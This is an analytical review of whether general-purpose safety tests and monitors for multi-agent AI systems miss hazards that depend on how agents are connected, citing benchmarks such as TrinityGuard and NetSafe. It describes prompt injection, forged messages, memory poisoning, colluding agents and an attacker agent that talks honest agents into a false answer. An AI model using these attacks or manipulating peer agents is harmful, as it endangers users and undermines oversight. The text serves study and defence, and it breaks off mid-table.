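# The cost of generality in safety tools for multi-agent AI systems

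## Agent networks and the argument about general safety tools

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages while they work on one task or share one environment. Developers build these systems to divide long jobs among specialized agents, but the channels that carry useful work between agents can also carry mistakes and malicious text. Their safety tools include tests before release and software that watches messages and actions while the agents run. Many of these tools are general, meaning they work unchanged however the agents are connected. It is an open question whether general tools miss hazards that arise only when agents are connected in certain ways.

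### Agents and multi-agent systems

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and messages, to carry out a task. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text, so an agent also needs ordinary software around it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts: code that turns the model's output into actions, code that feeds the results back, connections to outside tools, and memory. Many agents run in a loop called ReAct, in which the model writes a plan, takes an action, reads the result and plans again.

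A research team of four agents is one example of an agent network. A user asks whether heavy rain in some region has become more common since 1950. The coordinator splits the question into jobs and writes the final answer. The web reader looks for weather records and opens pages, the coder writes and runs a program to analyse the numbers, and the reviewer checks the others' work. All four can run on the same model, but they differ in their instructions, their tools and the text they read.

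Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review paper), define a multi-agent system as one with at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, stored data, group decisions or delegated actions. Four copies of one model in four roles are therefore a multi-agent system, but a single agent that drafts, criticises and corrects a text is not, however many times it calls a model.

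### The shapes of a network

Topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. It can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each agent and an arrow for each channel, pointing in the direction information flows. Under the convention in *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of memory leakage between agents, an arrow from the web reader to the coder means that the coder sees the web reader's output. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) uses the same convention.

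In a chain, the web reader passes its findings to the coder, the coder passes results to the reviewer, and the reviewer passes everything to the coordinator. Adding a channel from the coordinator back to the web reader turns the chain into a ring. In a star, the coordinator is the hub, and the other three agents can reach each other only through it. A tree is a star with more layers. In a team of twenty, for example, the coordinator might direct a research manager and a coding manager, each with workers of its own. A complete graph has a channel between every pair of agents. A mesh usually has somewhat fewer channels, but still enough to provide several routes between most pairs.

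The shapes differ in how many channels they need and in how many steps a message may have to take. For *n* agents with two-way channels, the counts are:

| Topology | Channels | Most steps between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | *n* − 1 | *n* − 1 |
| Ring | *n* | half of *n*, rounded down |
| Star | *n* − 1 | 2 |
| Tree | *n* − 1 | at most twice the number of levels below the root |
| Mesh | usually between ring and complete graph | depends on the mesh |
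| Complete graph | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 1 |

Software that inspects every channel has nine to watch in a ten-agent star and 45 in a ten-agent complete graph.

"Mesh" has no settled meaning. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, an experiment on how biased answers spread among five agents, give each agent in their mesh the answers of three of its four peers. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), a mesh is a dense directed graph with redundant paths, but individual agents can still have few links, and the agent that the attacker reaches first has a link to only one other. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, mean a group of peers with no central coordinator, a definition that is as much about authority as about channels. In Swarms' *Multi-Agent Structures Catalog*, the documentation of a software library, the function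 `mesh_swarm` has agents take tasks in turn from a shared queue, and the description mentions no channels between agents. Nobody can apply a finding about "meshes" from one of these works to another without first checking which agents can send messages to which others.

"Chain" also has different meanings in different papers. In Chataigner and colleagues' chain, each agent sees only the answer of the agent immediately before it. In *COOP²* (2026), a chain is a speaking order, and each agent broadcasts to all later speakers, so the graph for four agents has six arrows instead of the three in a plain chain.

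### Hierarchies, debates, swarms and markets

Developers more often describe their systems by everyday names, which map onto graphs only roughly.

A hierarchy is a star or a tree. Reid and colleagues describe the star as a central orchestrator with specialised delegates and include research pipelines among their examples, so the four-agent team, with its coordinator at the hub, is a typical case. The delegates generally do not see the whole task. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a tree in which the working agents are the leaves, a manager oversees each of the two main branches, and a supervisor sits at the root.

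In a debate, several agents answer the same question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, until a vote or a judge decides the final answer. This makes the communication graph dense. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) treats the LLM-Debate design as a complete graph spread over time, because in each round every agent reads what all the agents wrote in the previous round. Papers don't apply these labels consistently, though, and *ST-EVO* (2026) lists a system called LLM-Debate among those whose agents work in parallel with no explicit communication.

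Reid and colleagues use "swarm" to mean a set of peers with no central control and frequent messages in many directions. Programmers also use the word for something close to a hierarchy. For example, *Claude Code Swarms* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's coding assistant, uses it for a group in which a lead agent delegates to teammates, although the teammates also coordinate with each other.

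A market is an agent network whose agents belong to different people or firms. The agents' goals may conflict, and the graph can take any shape. The research team would become a small market if the coordinator hired its web reader from another company. A system can also use a market's rules without having separate owners. In the Swarms library's `AuctionSwarm`, each agent bids its confidence and an estimated cost for a task, and an auctioneer picks the winner, but one developer may have built every bidder.

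### What the graph leaves out

Architecture is a broader term than topology. It includes the communication graph, the order in which agents act, their roles, what each can see, and how the system reaches its final decision. Two systems can have the same graph and differ in all the other respects. Chataigner and colleagues capture much of this by writing a system as a triple (*G*, *S*, *f*), where *G* is the communication graph, *S* is the schedule of which agents act in each round, and *f* is the rule that turns the agents' answers into one decision.

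Suppose the four research agents form the same complete graph in two systems. In the first, all four answer separately, read each other's answers, answer again and take a majority vote. In the second, they speak in turn, starting with the web reader and ending with the coordinator, which decides alone. If the web reader picks up a false rainfall figure, the other three agents form their first answers before seeing it in the voting system, but after reading it in the system where they speak in turn.

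Roles can vary on a fixed graph too. Hagag and colleagues kept the star graph but changed how the hub divided the labour. In some setups, one executor received a whole plan. In others, it performed a single action and reported back, or two to four specialists each held only some of the tools. In a web-browsing task, for example, one specialist could open addresses and another could only click. The share of harmful tasks the system completed changed with the division of labour. They separately varied memory, from private notes for each agent to a full shared history of actions, observations and reasoning.

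Shared memory can even replace direct messages. *Proxifield* (2026) includes, for comparison, a "blackboard" design in which agents communicate only by adding to a common store and reading what the others have added. A graph of their direct messages would have no arrows, even though any agent can influence any other through the store.

A graph also shows only how agents could communicate. *MESA* (2026), a method for finding the channels that matter most for security, starts from the observation that operators can read the topology from a system's configuration before they deploy it, but which messages shape the final output depends on the run. The reviewer may have a channel to the coordinator in every run, but the coordinator may ignore its messages. In some systems, agents can also create or remove other agents on demand, which changes the dots in the graph.

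Other definitions also separate the communication graph from the rest of the system. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) distinguishes topology from control flow, the order of operations, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) lists an orchestration policy separately from the communication topology. Yang and colleagues go furthest, treating topology as one of eight dimensions of a system's configuration. The other seven are message protocols, team composition, decision-making, stored state, membership, authority, and oversight. Yang and colleagues warn that these dimensions often change together. An experimenter who replaces a star topology with a mesh may also change which information each agent sees and which tools it may use, and then cannot attribute the difference in safety to the graph alone.

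### The vocabulary of attack and defence

Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. For example, the web reader might open a page containing a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The attack works because a model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trace it to what they call instruction boundary collapse, a failure to separate instructions from content.

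Misinformation is a false claim that agents accept and pass on as true. It contains no command and doesn't require an attacker, since it can come from a page that gives the wrong rainfall totals by mistake.

A guard is software that inspects messages or actions at run time and can block or change them. A monitor watches and raises an alarm, but leaves any action to a person or another program.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the aim. An attempt may be one message, one agent or one whole run, so the rate means little unless the unit is stated. Yang and colleagues caution that a rate of 60% in one benchmark may measure a different event from 60% in another. A single rate also does not show how far an attack got, so Hagag and colleagues record four outcomes: the system refuses at the planning stage, refuses after an agent delegates the task, carries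 out some harmful actions, or completes the harmful task.

### The argument in four premises

A general tool is a safety test, monitor or guard that works unchanged on any architecture. A topology-aware tool uses the pattern of connections between agents in its scoring, placement or response. The argument against relying on general tools alone is as follows.

1. Some hazards depend on the architecture.
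2. A general tool scores only what all architectures share.
3. What all architectures share does not settle how large those hazards are.
4. Topology-aware tools do better at comparable expense.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that a general tool will misjudge the size of some hazards. Without premise 4, a developer would have little reason to switch, since a tool that fits everything may be worth some misjudgement.

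Premise 1 is a causal claim, so an experimenter can test it by removing one feature of the architecture, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the harm changes. Yang and colleagues sort the possible results into three kinds. An inherited effect stays much as it was. An amplified effect was already possible, but interaction makes it more likely or more serious. A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps combine. Collusion and similar hazards have no meaning for agents that do not interact, so to test for them the experimenter has to keep the agents together and compare different versions of the relation between them. The premise would be false if every hazard stayed the same whichever channel, hub or voting rule the experimenter removed. It would also be false if hazards appeared in all groups of agents alike, however they were connected, since that would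 show only that groups differ from single agents. The evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests, because Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that have a single-agent counterpart, and only six of them ran the single-agent comparison.

According to Premise 2, a general tool scores only messages, actions and the final output, which every architecture has. Someone could refute this by building one tool that runs unchanged on stars, debates and swarms and still takes account of the connections between agents, perhaps by inferring them from a log of who sent what to whom.

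Premise 3 could be false even if Premise 1 were true. Suppose a hub copies an injected instruction to three agents, where a chain would have delivered it to one. The harm depends on the topology, but a tool that scored every message would detect the greater danger without knowing the topology, because it would find three suspicious messages instead of one. Premise 3 therefore depends on cases where the messages don't reveal the difference in danger. For example, a reviewer's objection might block the coder's program in one team and count only as advice in another, with the same messages up to the moment the program runs. In symbols, let *X* be everything a general tool can score and *A* the architecture. Premise 3 says that, for some hazards, P(harm | *X*, *A*) differs from P(harm | *X*). Refuting it would require showing that, for every hazard, knowing *A* doesn't improve a prediction of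 harm already based on *X*.

Testing Premise 4 requires comparing general and topology-aware tools on the same systems and the same attacks, at equal false-alarm rates and similar cost. Attack success rates from separate papers cannot settle it, for the reason Yang and colleagues give. The premise would be false if general tools let through no more harm than topology-aware ones under those conditions. That could happen even if Premises 1 to 3 are true, because a general guard that stopped nearly every attack on entry would leave a topology-aware tool little to improve on, whatever effect the network would have had on those attacks. The premise would also be in doubt if a topology-aware tool lost its advantage as soon as the network changed, because the operator would then have to pay for a new tool with each new design.

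## What it means for a tool to fit every architecture, and what that can cost

Developers call a safety tool general when it runs with any agent software, works on any communication graph, or covers any kind of harm. A tool can have one of these properties without the other two, and each has its own drawbacks.

### Frameworks, topologies and threats

A framework is a software library for building agents, such as AutoGen, LangGraph or CrewAI. Each framework starts agents and stores messages in its own way, so a tool that works across frameworks needs a small adapter for each one, while the rest of its code stays the same. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation library whose adapter needs only two functions, one to run the agent and one to fetch its messages. The adapter is this small because an agent may be a piece of Python, a command-line program or a service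 on someone else's computer, so a developer can assume little more than that it runs and produces messages.

A tool that is general across topologies works on a chain, a star or a complete graph, and its results mean the same thing on each. An adapter alone doesn't make a tool general in this way, because it fetches the messages but doesn't identify which agents could have read them.

Experiments that vary the framework and the topology separately show that each affects safety on its own. Emde and colleagues built the same designs in three frameworks, with the same topologies, tools and step limits, and ran each with three mid-priced models. In ConVerse, one of their benchmarks, an attacking agent talks to a defending agent. On average, the share of attacks resisted was 20 percentage points higher in the best framework than in the worst on travel-planning tasks, and 16 points higher on real-estate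 tasks. Changing the model made a difference of 17 and 18 points, respectively. Gemini 3.0 Flash resisted 60% of the travel-planning attacks in LangGraph and 93.8% in LlamaIndex, with the same graph. The frameworks differed in their built-in prompts, their error messages and how they attach tools. Emde and colleagues warn that results for single combinations are noisy, so the averages are stronger evidence than the Gemini example.

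*TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, compares several topologies within one framework. In one attack, some of the agents collude, and the benchmark measures the share of cases in which at least one agent uses the attacker's tool. With GPT-4o in AutoGen, that share was 14% for Magentic-One (which has a central orchestrator), 26% for a swarm and 48% for agents that speak in rotation. With the same model in CrewAI, it was 34% for a centralised design and 46% for a decentralised one. The two centralised designs differ by 20 points, so knowing that a design is centralised predicts little unless the framework is also known.

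Public data often make it impossible to separate the effect of a system's topology from the effect of its log format. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, diagnose failures from the logs of 851 runs in three frameworks. All the ChatDev logs come from layered pipelines, all the Magentic logs from a centralised design, and all the MetaGPT logs from agents that share a pool of messages. If a detector works on ChatDev and fails on MetaGPT, nobody can tell from these logs whether the new topology or the new log format caused it to fail.

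The range of threats a tool covers is separate from the range of architectures it fits. *GUARDIAN* represents the agents' exchanges over time as a graph and looks for abnormal agents and channels. This method can handle many topologies, but it mainly targets hallucinations and errors that spread between agents. Shanghai AI Lab's *AgentDoG*, by contrast, checks an agent's whole sequence of observations, reasoning and actions for a wide range of unsafe behaviour, but that sequence doesn't map the channels between agents.

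### TrinityGuard as a worked case

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) aim for all three kinds of generality in *TrinityGuard*. Their three-layer tool tests a multi-agent system before release and can monitor it while it runs.

The bottom layer is the adapter. It can list the agents, route messages and run tasks. It also includes a message hook, a point in the code where the tool can intercept a message between sender and receiver. To use TrinityGuard with a new framework, a developer rewrites only this layer.

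The middle layer uses those basic abilities to carry out attacks and keep records. It can write directly to an agent, forge a message between two agents, poison an agent's memory, register a malicious tool or impersonate a trusted colleague. It also logs each message, tool call and change in an agent's state as an event.

The top layer holds 20 test modules, one for each risk. Each module contains a fixed set of attacks, a language model that writes more attacks to suit the target, a list of the middle-layer operations the attacks need, and instructions for a judge. The judge, another language model, decides whether the response is unsafe. Each risk also has a monitor agent that reads the event log during real use and raises alerts.

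The 20 risks fall into three tiers according to what a single test examines. Wang and colleagues applied all of them to 300 automatically generated systems, with these results:

| Tier | One test examines | Risks | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | one agent | prompt injection, jailbreak, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, unauthorised code execution, hallucination, memory poisoning, tool misuse | 6.8% |
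| Communication | one channel | malicious propagation, misinformation amplification, insecure output handling, goal drift, message tampering, identity spoofing | 13.2% |
| System | one whole run | cascading failure, sandbox escape, insufficient monitoring, group hallucination, malicious emergence, rogue agent | 1.3% |

For a single-agent risk, the score is the average pass rate over all agents. For a communication risk, the tool injects hostile text into each channel in turn, checks how the receiving agent behaves, and averages the results over all channels. For a system risk, the judge checks the record of each whole run for any broken safety rule, and the score is the share of runs without one. The system's overall score is a weighted average of these scores. Across the 300 systems, it came to 7.1%, which matches an equally weighted average of the 20 risks.

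Wang and colleagues group the 300 systems by subject area. Coding systems did worst, at 5.7%, and scheduling systems best, at 8.3%. They do not group the systems by topology, so the results can't show whether chains fared better than stars. The systems could have varied somewhat in shape, because the generator described in *EvoAgentX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds either straight sequences of tasks or more general graphs with branches and parallel paths. Each node in those graphs is a task, however, and one task can involve several agents, so even a count of the workflow shapes would not show how many systems used each communication topology.

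The pass rates are also so close to zero that any effect of architecture would be hard to detect. Database and research systems passed none of the system-level tests, so two database systems would both score 0% even if one were much more dangerous than the other. Comparing topologies would require attacks of moderate strength that only some designs survive.

Four case studies come closer to a comparison of structures. Wang and colleagues took them from AutoGen's official examples: a pair of agents for financial analysis, a team of four game designers, a travel planner with three agents, and a deep-research system that splits a question into sub-tasks. All four failed every test of prompt injection, jailbreaking, memory poisoning and malicious propagation. On cascading failure, where one fault sets off others, the deep-research system passed 2 of 8 tests and the other three passed none. Wang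 and colleagues take this to suggest that "hierarchical governance is essential for emergent safety".

Two passes are too few to support that conclusion. If two passes fell at random among the 32 tests, both would land in the same system about 23% of the time. The deep-research system also failed all 30 tests of the other five system-level risks. It differs from the other systems in its task, agents and tools as well as its hierarchy, so even a large difference in results would not show that the hierarchy was the cause.

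### What the averages lose

TrinityGuard takes some account of topology. Its description of a system lists every channel, and it tests each one. Its whole-run tests also reflect the topology indirectly, because an instruction that travels further has more chances to break a safety rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of testing, with all the agents assembled as they will be in use and interacting over several rounds, because agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe system. Users can also write a module for any hazard missing from TrinityGuard's list of 20.

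Averaging over channels loses information about how they are connected. Reconnecting all the channels in a different pattern can change the danger, but the average stays the same as long as each channel keeps its own pass rate.

Three hypothetical systems each have six agents joined by two-way channels, one in a chain, one in a star and one in a complete graph. An attacker plants a bad instruction in one agent and wants it to reach another. If every channel passes the instruction on half the time, independently of the others, a test of any single channel comes out safe half the time, and all three systems get the same communication score of 50%.

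In the chain, an instruction must cross five channels to get from one end to the other, and the chance of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Two outer agents of the star are two channels apart, so the chance is 0.5², or 25%. In the complete graph, the direct channel fails half the time, and each of the four two-step routes through another agent fails three-quarters of the time. These five routes share no channels, so the chance that all fail is 0.5 × 0.75⁴, or about 16%, and the instruction gets through at least 84% of the time. Including longer routes raises the figure to about 92%.

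The 3% for the chain depends on the attacker starting as far as possible from the target. Averaged over all pairs of agents, the instruction arrives 27% of the time in the chain, 33% in the star and 92% in the complete graph, so the chain and the star are nearly alike by that measure.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose the agents all run the same model, and a given instruction persuades either every agent or none. Half of all instructions then reach every agent in all three systems, and the other half reach none. The communication score is still 50%, but it now accurately measures the danger in each system. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between independence and complete agreement, so the example proves that systems with equal channel scores can differ greatly in risk, but not that they usually do.

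If two systems get the same score but carry different risks, any single risk estimate based on that score must be wrong for at least one of them, by at least half the gap between their risks. For the 3% chain and the 84% complete graph, that is an error of at least about 40 percentage points. A pass mark doesn't help, because the two systems either both pass or both fail.

Averages over agents have the same weakness when the agents stay the same and only their arrangement changes. In *Position*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents decide on invented credit applications as a regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. The agents spoke in turn, and the last one made the decision. Across all 24 possible orders, with nothing else changed, the approval rate of small models ranged from 67% to above 95%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the spread for small models as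 59 points, so the exact size is uncertain.) When the agents voted separately and a judge combined their votes, order no longer mattered, but a small Llama model approved about 98% of applicants, including nearly all of those with poor credit. Testing each agent alone would give the same result for all these arrangements. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify safety from runs under one fixed architecture. Their broader claim that topology, not the model, determines safety goes further than their data support. In the voting design, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit, so the choice of model also changed the outcome.

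Publishing a measure of spread beside the average would help with some of this. *AURA* (2025), a method for scoring the risk of an agent's actions, adds a coefficient that separates evenly spread low risk from a low average with one or two bad spots. On a star, such a coefficient could draw attention to a single weak channel. It would not help in the six-agent example, where every channel has the same score and the spread is zero in all three systems, because it does not measure how the channels join into routes. An operator could do the route calculation with the list of channels and the result for each, which TrinityGuard already collects.

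### The cost of generality as a quantity

"Cost" here means extra harm, and it needs a comparison. Let *H*(*g*, *a*) be the harm that a general tool *g* lets through on architecture *a*, for instance the share of attacks that succeed. Let *T*(*a*) be all the tools that someone could run on *a* with no more false alarms and no more expense than *g*. The cost of generality on that architecture is

cost(*g*, *a*) = *H*(*g*, *a*) − the smallest *H*(*t*, *a*) for any tool *t* in *T*(*a*).

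The cost is never negative, because *T*(*a*) includes *g*. Without the limits on false alarms and expense, a tailored guard could outperform *g* just by blocking nearly everything or calling a larger model.

For a whole set of architectures, there are two ways to combine the costs:

- worst-case cost = the largest cost(*g*, *a*) for any *a* in the set;
- average cost = the sum of *w*(*a*) × cost(*g*, *a*), where *w*(*a*) is the share of deployed systems that have architecture *a*.

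Some invented figures show how far apart they can be.

| Architecture | Attacks that succeed with the general tool | Attacks that succeed with the best tailored tool | Cost | Share of systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 12% | 10% | 2 points | 85% |
| Chain | 15% | 14% | 1 point | 5% |
| Debate | 40% | 15% | 25 points | 5% |
| Market | 60% | 58% | 2 points | 5% |

The worst-case cost of generality is 25 points and the average is 3.1. A company that mostly runs stars could reasonably keep the general tool, but one that runs debates should not. The market is the most dangerous architecture in the table, but its cost of generality is only 2 points because no tool does much better there than the general one.

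Statisticians call this kind of difference regret. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define a prediction rule's regret as its error minus the error of the best available rule on the same data. They look for the rule whose largest regret across many kinds of data is as small as possible, and they use a small example to show how minimising the largest raw error instead can go wrong. Rule A has an error of 0.04 on clean data and 0.29 on noisy data, while rule B has errors of 0.25 and 0.26. B has the smaller maximum error, but the noise would increase any rule's error. A's error is only 0.03 higher than B's on the noisy data, whereas B's is 0.21 higher than A's on the clean data. Similarly, a developer who tuned a general guard to the market in the table could lose a lot of protection elsewhere for almost no gain.

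Worst-case regret also has faults. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, it favours a rule with errors of 0.5 and 0.9 over one with errors of just above 0.5 and 0.4, because the first does negligibly better on the data where both do badly. This is a good reason to report the average cost as well.

An operator who can't predict which architectures will come next is safer judging a tool by its worst case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result for AI systems that learn from rewards. A system's behaviour stays close to the best possible under every change of environment if and only if it comes close to minimising the worst-case expected regret. With safety tools, someone can always invent a strange architecture on which a given guard fails, so a worst-case cost means little until its author states which architectures it covers.

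Nobody can measure exactly how much effectiveness a safety tool loses by being general, because nobody knows the best possible tool for an architecture. But an experimenter can compare the general tool with the best existing tailored tool, and the difference between them is a lower bound on the loss.

Among the works covered so far, Liu and colleagues come closest to directly measuring what a general tool loses, although they study ordinary failures, not attacks. They asked a language model to read each log and mark which of 14 types of failure had occurred, first from the log alone and then with information about the topology. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, weights every failure type equally, and reaches 1 for perfect answers. Topology information raised the score from 0.173 to 0.350 for a small model, GPT-mini, and from 0.372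 to 0.399 for GPT-5.4. The small model with topology information nearly matched the large model without it, at a projected 6% of the price. On these figures, doing without topology information, as a general judge must, lowers the score much more when the budget allows only a small model.

The small model's large gain may come mostly from the fact that each framework in the main data has only one topology. The topology information included how often each type of failure had occurred under that topology in 400 earlier logs. These frequencies would help just as much in the main data if failures depended on the framework and had nothing to do with the topology. On a separate set of 961 logs with planted faults, which covers more frameworks and topologies, the gains were much smaller (0.017 for GPT-mini and 0.036 for GPT-5.4), and the stronger model gained more.

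### Failures that look like a cost of generality

A general tool can do badly on a new architecture for reasons that have nothing to do with its generality.

One gap in TrinityGuard's coverage is that none of its 20 risks concerns the order in which agents speak, so it has no test aimed at the swings that Bajaj and colleagues found. But someone could write a module that shuffles the order of any sequential system and compares the results, and it would be as general as the other 20. This gap is therefore a reason to add a test to TrinityGuard, rather than a reason to avoid building general tools.

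Another is a shift in the data, where the cases a detector is used on differ from those it was trained on. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on simple features of the logs, then tested it on a framework that was not in its training data. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.490 to 0.226. Eight of its 17 features described the topology, so a topology-aware tool also did much worse under the shift. The usual remedy is to train on more varied logs, which is as easy to do for a general tool as for a specialized one.

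The last is a mismatch between the threat a tool was built for and the threat it is tested against. If a detector made only to catch false claims does poorly against forged instructions on a new topology, the cause may be the new threat. The experimenter has to test the detector against forged instructions on the old topology before blaming the new one.

To isolate the cost of generality, an experimenter should hold the threat constant, give the general tool any test it lacks, and train it on logs from all the architectures in the study before comparing it with a tailored tool.

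### The case for general tools

The strongest practical argument for general tools is that they save work. Suppose a team wants to test for 20 risks in five frameworks and on five topologies. It would have to write and maintain 500 tests if each combination had its own, but only 20 modules and five adapters if it shared them as TrinityGuard does. Emde and colleagues measured part of this saving by rebuilding two benchmarks on their common interface. The code that connects a benchmark to the system under test shrank from 1,982 lines to 343 for one and from 778 to 71 for the other. Safety tools also need constant updates as models and attacks change, and a specialized tool that nobody has updated for a year may protect its architecture less well than a well-maintained general one.

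The saving is smaller for frameworks that handle memory or simultaneous work in unusual ways, because they need more than the minimum two-function adapter. Emde and colleagues tested their library with no more than five agents.

Specialized tools also divide data that is already scarce. Even with 851 logs, Liu and colleagues' main collection had fewer than 20 examples of several of the 14 failure types. A team that built a separate detector for each topology would have a handful of examples of some failures and none of others. A general detector can learn to recognize forged instructions using examples from every system where they have appeared.

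Common tests make results comparable. A customer choosing between a debate and a hierarchy can't learn much from two reports based on different attacks and judges. Wang and colleagues also tie each of their 20 risks to a code from OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Malicious propagation and message tampering, for example, both fall under the code ASI07. Shared names let a buyer, an auditor and a developer refer to the same problem, however the agents are connected. But as the six-agent example shows, two systems can get the same score on the same test while one is far more dangerous, so the customer should compare the results of whole runs before comparing averages over channels.

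Many applications also mix single agents with groups of agents, and *MAS-Guard* (2026) puts both under one runtime framework.

The strongest argument in 2026 is that some systems no longer have a fixed topology. In *DyTopo* (2026), each agent describes in words what it needs and what it can offer, and the software matches needs to offers and redraws the graph every round. In *TodyComm*, Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose new connections each round based on how the agents behave, for instance when an agent turns hostile partway through. They note that most existing methods keep one topology for the whole run.

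Commercial products have moved in the same direction. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), its coding assistant Claude Code can write its own multi-agent structure for the task at hand. Anthropic's documentation describes the result as a script that directs many subagents at once, for tasks such as searching a whole codebase for bugs or migrating 500 files. Claude Code also offers subagents that report only to the conversation that started them, and teams whose members message each other directly, according to another page of the documentation. An operator could hardly buy a guard for each structure in advance when Claude Code writes the structure only after the user types a request.

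This is a serious problem for tools fitted to one graph, but much less of one for tools that read the graph as it changes. DyTopo has to build each new graph before it can send messages, so a guard could receive a copy. Where no such record exists, a tool can try to infer the topology from the log. Liu and colleagues' method correctly identified the type of topology for 94% of their main logs. When they built all four types in a single framework, so that the framework gave no clues, accuracy was 76.5%, and 57% for agents that communicate through a shared pool.

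## How topology changes the spread of false claims

If Premise 1 is true of misinformation, the same false claim should do more harm in some networks than in others, even with the same agents and task. Two experiments have tested this, and their rankings of the topologies conflict. The chain was the safest design in one and among the most easily disturbed in the other.

### NetSafe and its ranking

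Systematic work on the question began in October 2024 with the preprint *NetSafe*. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed the same agents and the same kind of attacker in different graphs and measured how far false answers spread. They concluded that highly connected networks are more vulnerable, and that a network is safer when its agents are further, on average, from the attacker. The published version (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that larger systems are more vulnerable. Readers can check these claims against its fuller tables.

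Six agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, answer the same question over ten turns. In turn 1, each agent answers alone. In every later turn, each agent reads the latest answers and reasons of its neighbours, looks again at its own last response, and answers anew:

*R*ᵢ(*t*) = *M*(*Q*, *R*ᵢ(*t* − 1), *O*ᵢ(*t* − 1))

Here *M* is the language model, *Q* is the question, *R*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s response in turn *t*, and *O*ᵢ(*t* − 1) is the set of answers and reasons its neighbours gave in the previous turn. The topology affects only *O*, because it determines whose answers agent *i* reads. All six agents update at once, so the schedule is the same for every graph.

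One of the six agents is an attacker throughout, with instructions to defend a wrong answer as its own view and explain why agents who disagree are mistaken. In one run with two attackers, the agents had to judge the statement that the first law of thermodynamics says energy cannot be created or destroyed. An attacker called the statement false because it doesn't mention that energy changes form. An honest agent that had first answered correctly accepted this argument by the fourth turn and still accepted it in the tenth.

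The table shows the honest agents' average percentage accuracy after ten turns. The tasks were 153 factual statements to mark true or false, 127 multiple-choice commonsense questions and 113 school mathematics problems.

| Topology | Channels | Facts, no attacker | Facts, one attacker | Facts, two attackers | Commonsense, one attacker | Mathematics, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 81.4 | 65.4 | 83.7 |
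| Complete graph | 15 | 93.5 | 80.4 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 85.8 |
| Ring | 6 | 91.8 | 78.2 | 71.7 | 61.4 | 83.9 |
| Tree | 5 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 57.5 | 83.0 |
| Star | 10 | 92.9 | 66.8 | 57.0 | 53.5 | 84.8 |

The results for factual statements support Premise 1. Without an attacker, the five topologies scored within two points of each other. Adding one attacker lowered the chain's score by 9.5 points and the star's by 26.1, although both used the same model, attacker instructions and schedule.

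### Connections, hubs and dilution

The results in Yu and colleagues' paper don't fit their explanation of the ranking, which is that more connections mean more danger. The chain and the tree each have five channels but were nine points apart on facts. The complete graph has the most channels possible and ranked second on facts and first on mathematics.

The complete graph's lead in mathematics means little, because all five topologies scored within 2.8 points of each other. Yu and colleagues report variances between runs of about 0.001, which is a standard deviation of about 3 points if they measured accuracy as a fraction. The complete graph was also slightly better than the chain at mathematics with no attacker present.

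The claim about size has a similar problem. With one attacker, the star scored 66.8% on facts with five honest agents, 74.9% with seven and 71.1% with nine. The score fell between seven and nine agents, but the largest star still did better than the smallest.

The "star" was not a plain star either. Yu and colleagues report an efficiency of 0.833 for it, where efficiency is the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the number of steps between them. A plain star of six agents has an efficiency of 0.667. The reported efficiency and hub centrality both fit a hub whose five outer agents also form a ring, which makes ten channels instead of five. The 66.8% may therefore not apply to an ordinary hub-and-spoke system.

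The share of an agent's reading that comes from the attacker explains the spread of false claims better than the number of channels does. In both the complete graph and this star, where the attacker was the hub, every honest agent reads the attacker directly. But each outer agent in the star reads only three others, so the attacker supplies a third of what it reads, compared with a fifth in the complete graph. In the chain, the attacker sat at one end, where only one honest agent could read it directly. The results with two attackers fit this account. In the complete graph, two of the five agents that each honest agent reads are then lying, and that graph fell from second place to fourth on facts.

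The tree fits the pattern less well. The attacker at its root reached two agents directly, the same number as in the ring, but the tree scored three points lower. That may be noise, or it may be because an agent at the end of a branch hears from only one other agent and can't check what it hears against another source.

### Predicting danger from the graph

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the ranking without running any agents. They calculated three static measures, one from the graph alone and two from the graph and the attacker's position in it. They then used Kendall's tau to compare each measure's ranking of the topologies with the ranking by final accuracy. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

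| Measure | Facts | Commonsense | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Attacker's eigenvector centrality (high if its neighbours are themselves well connected) | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.57 |
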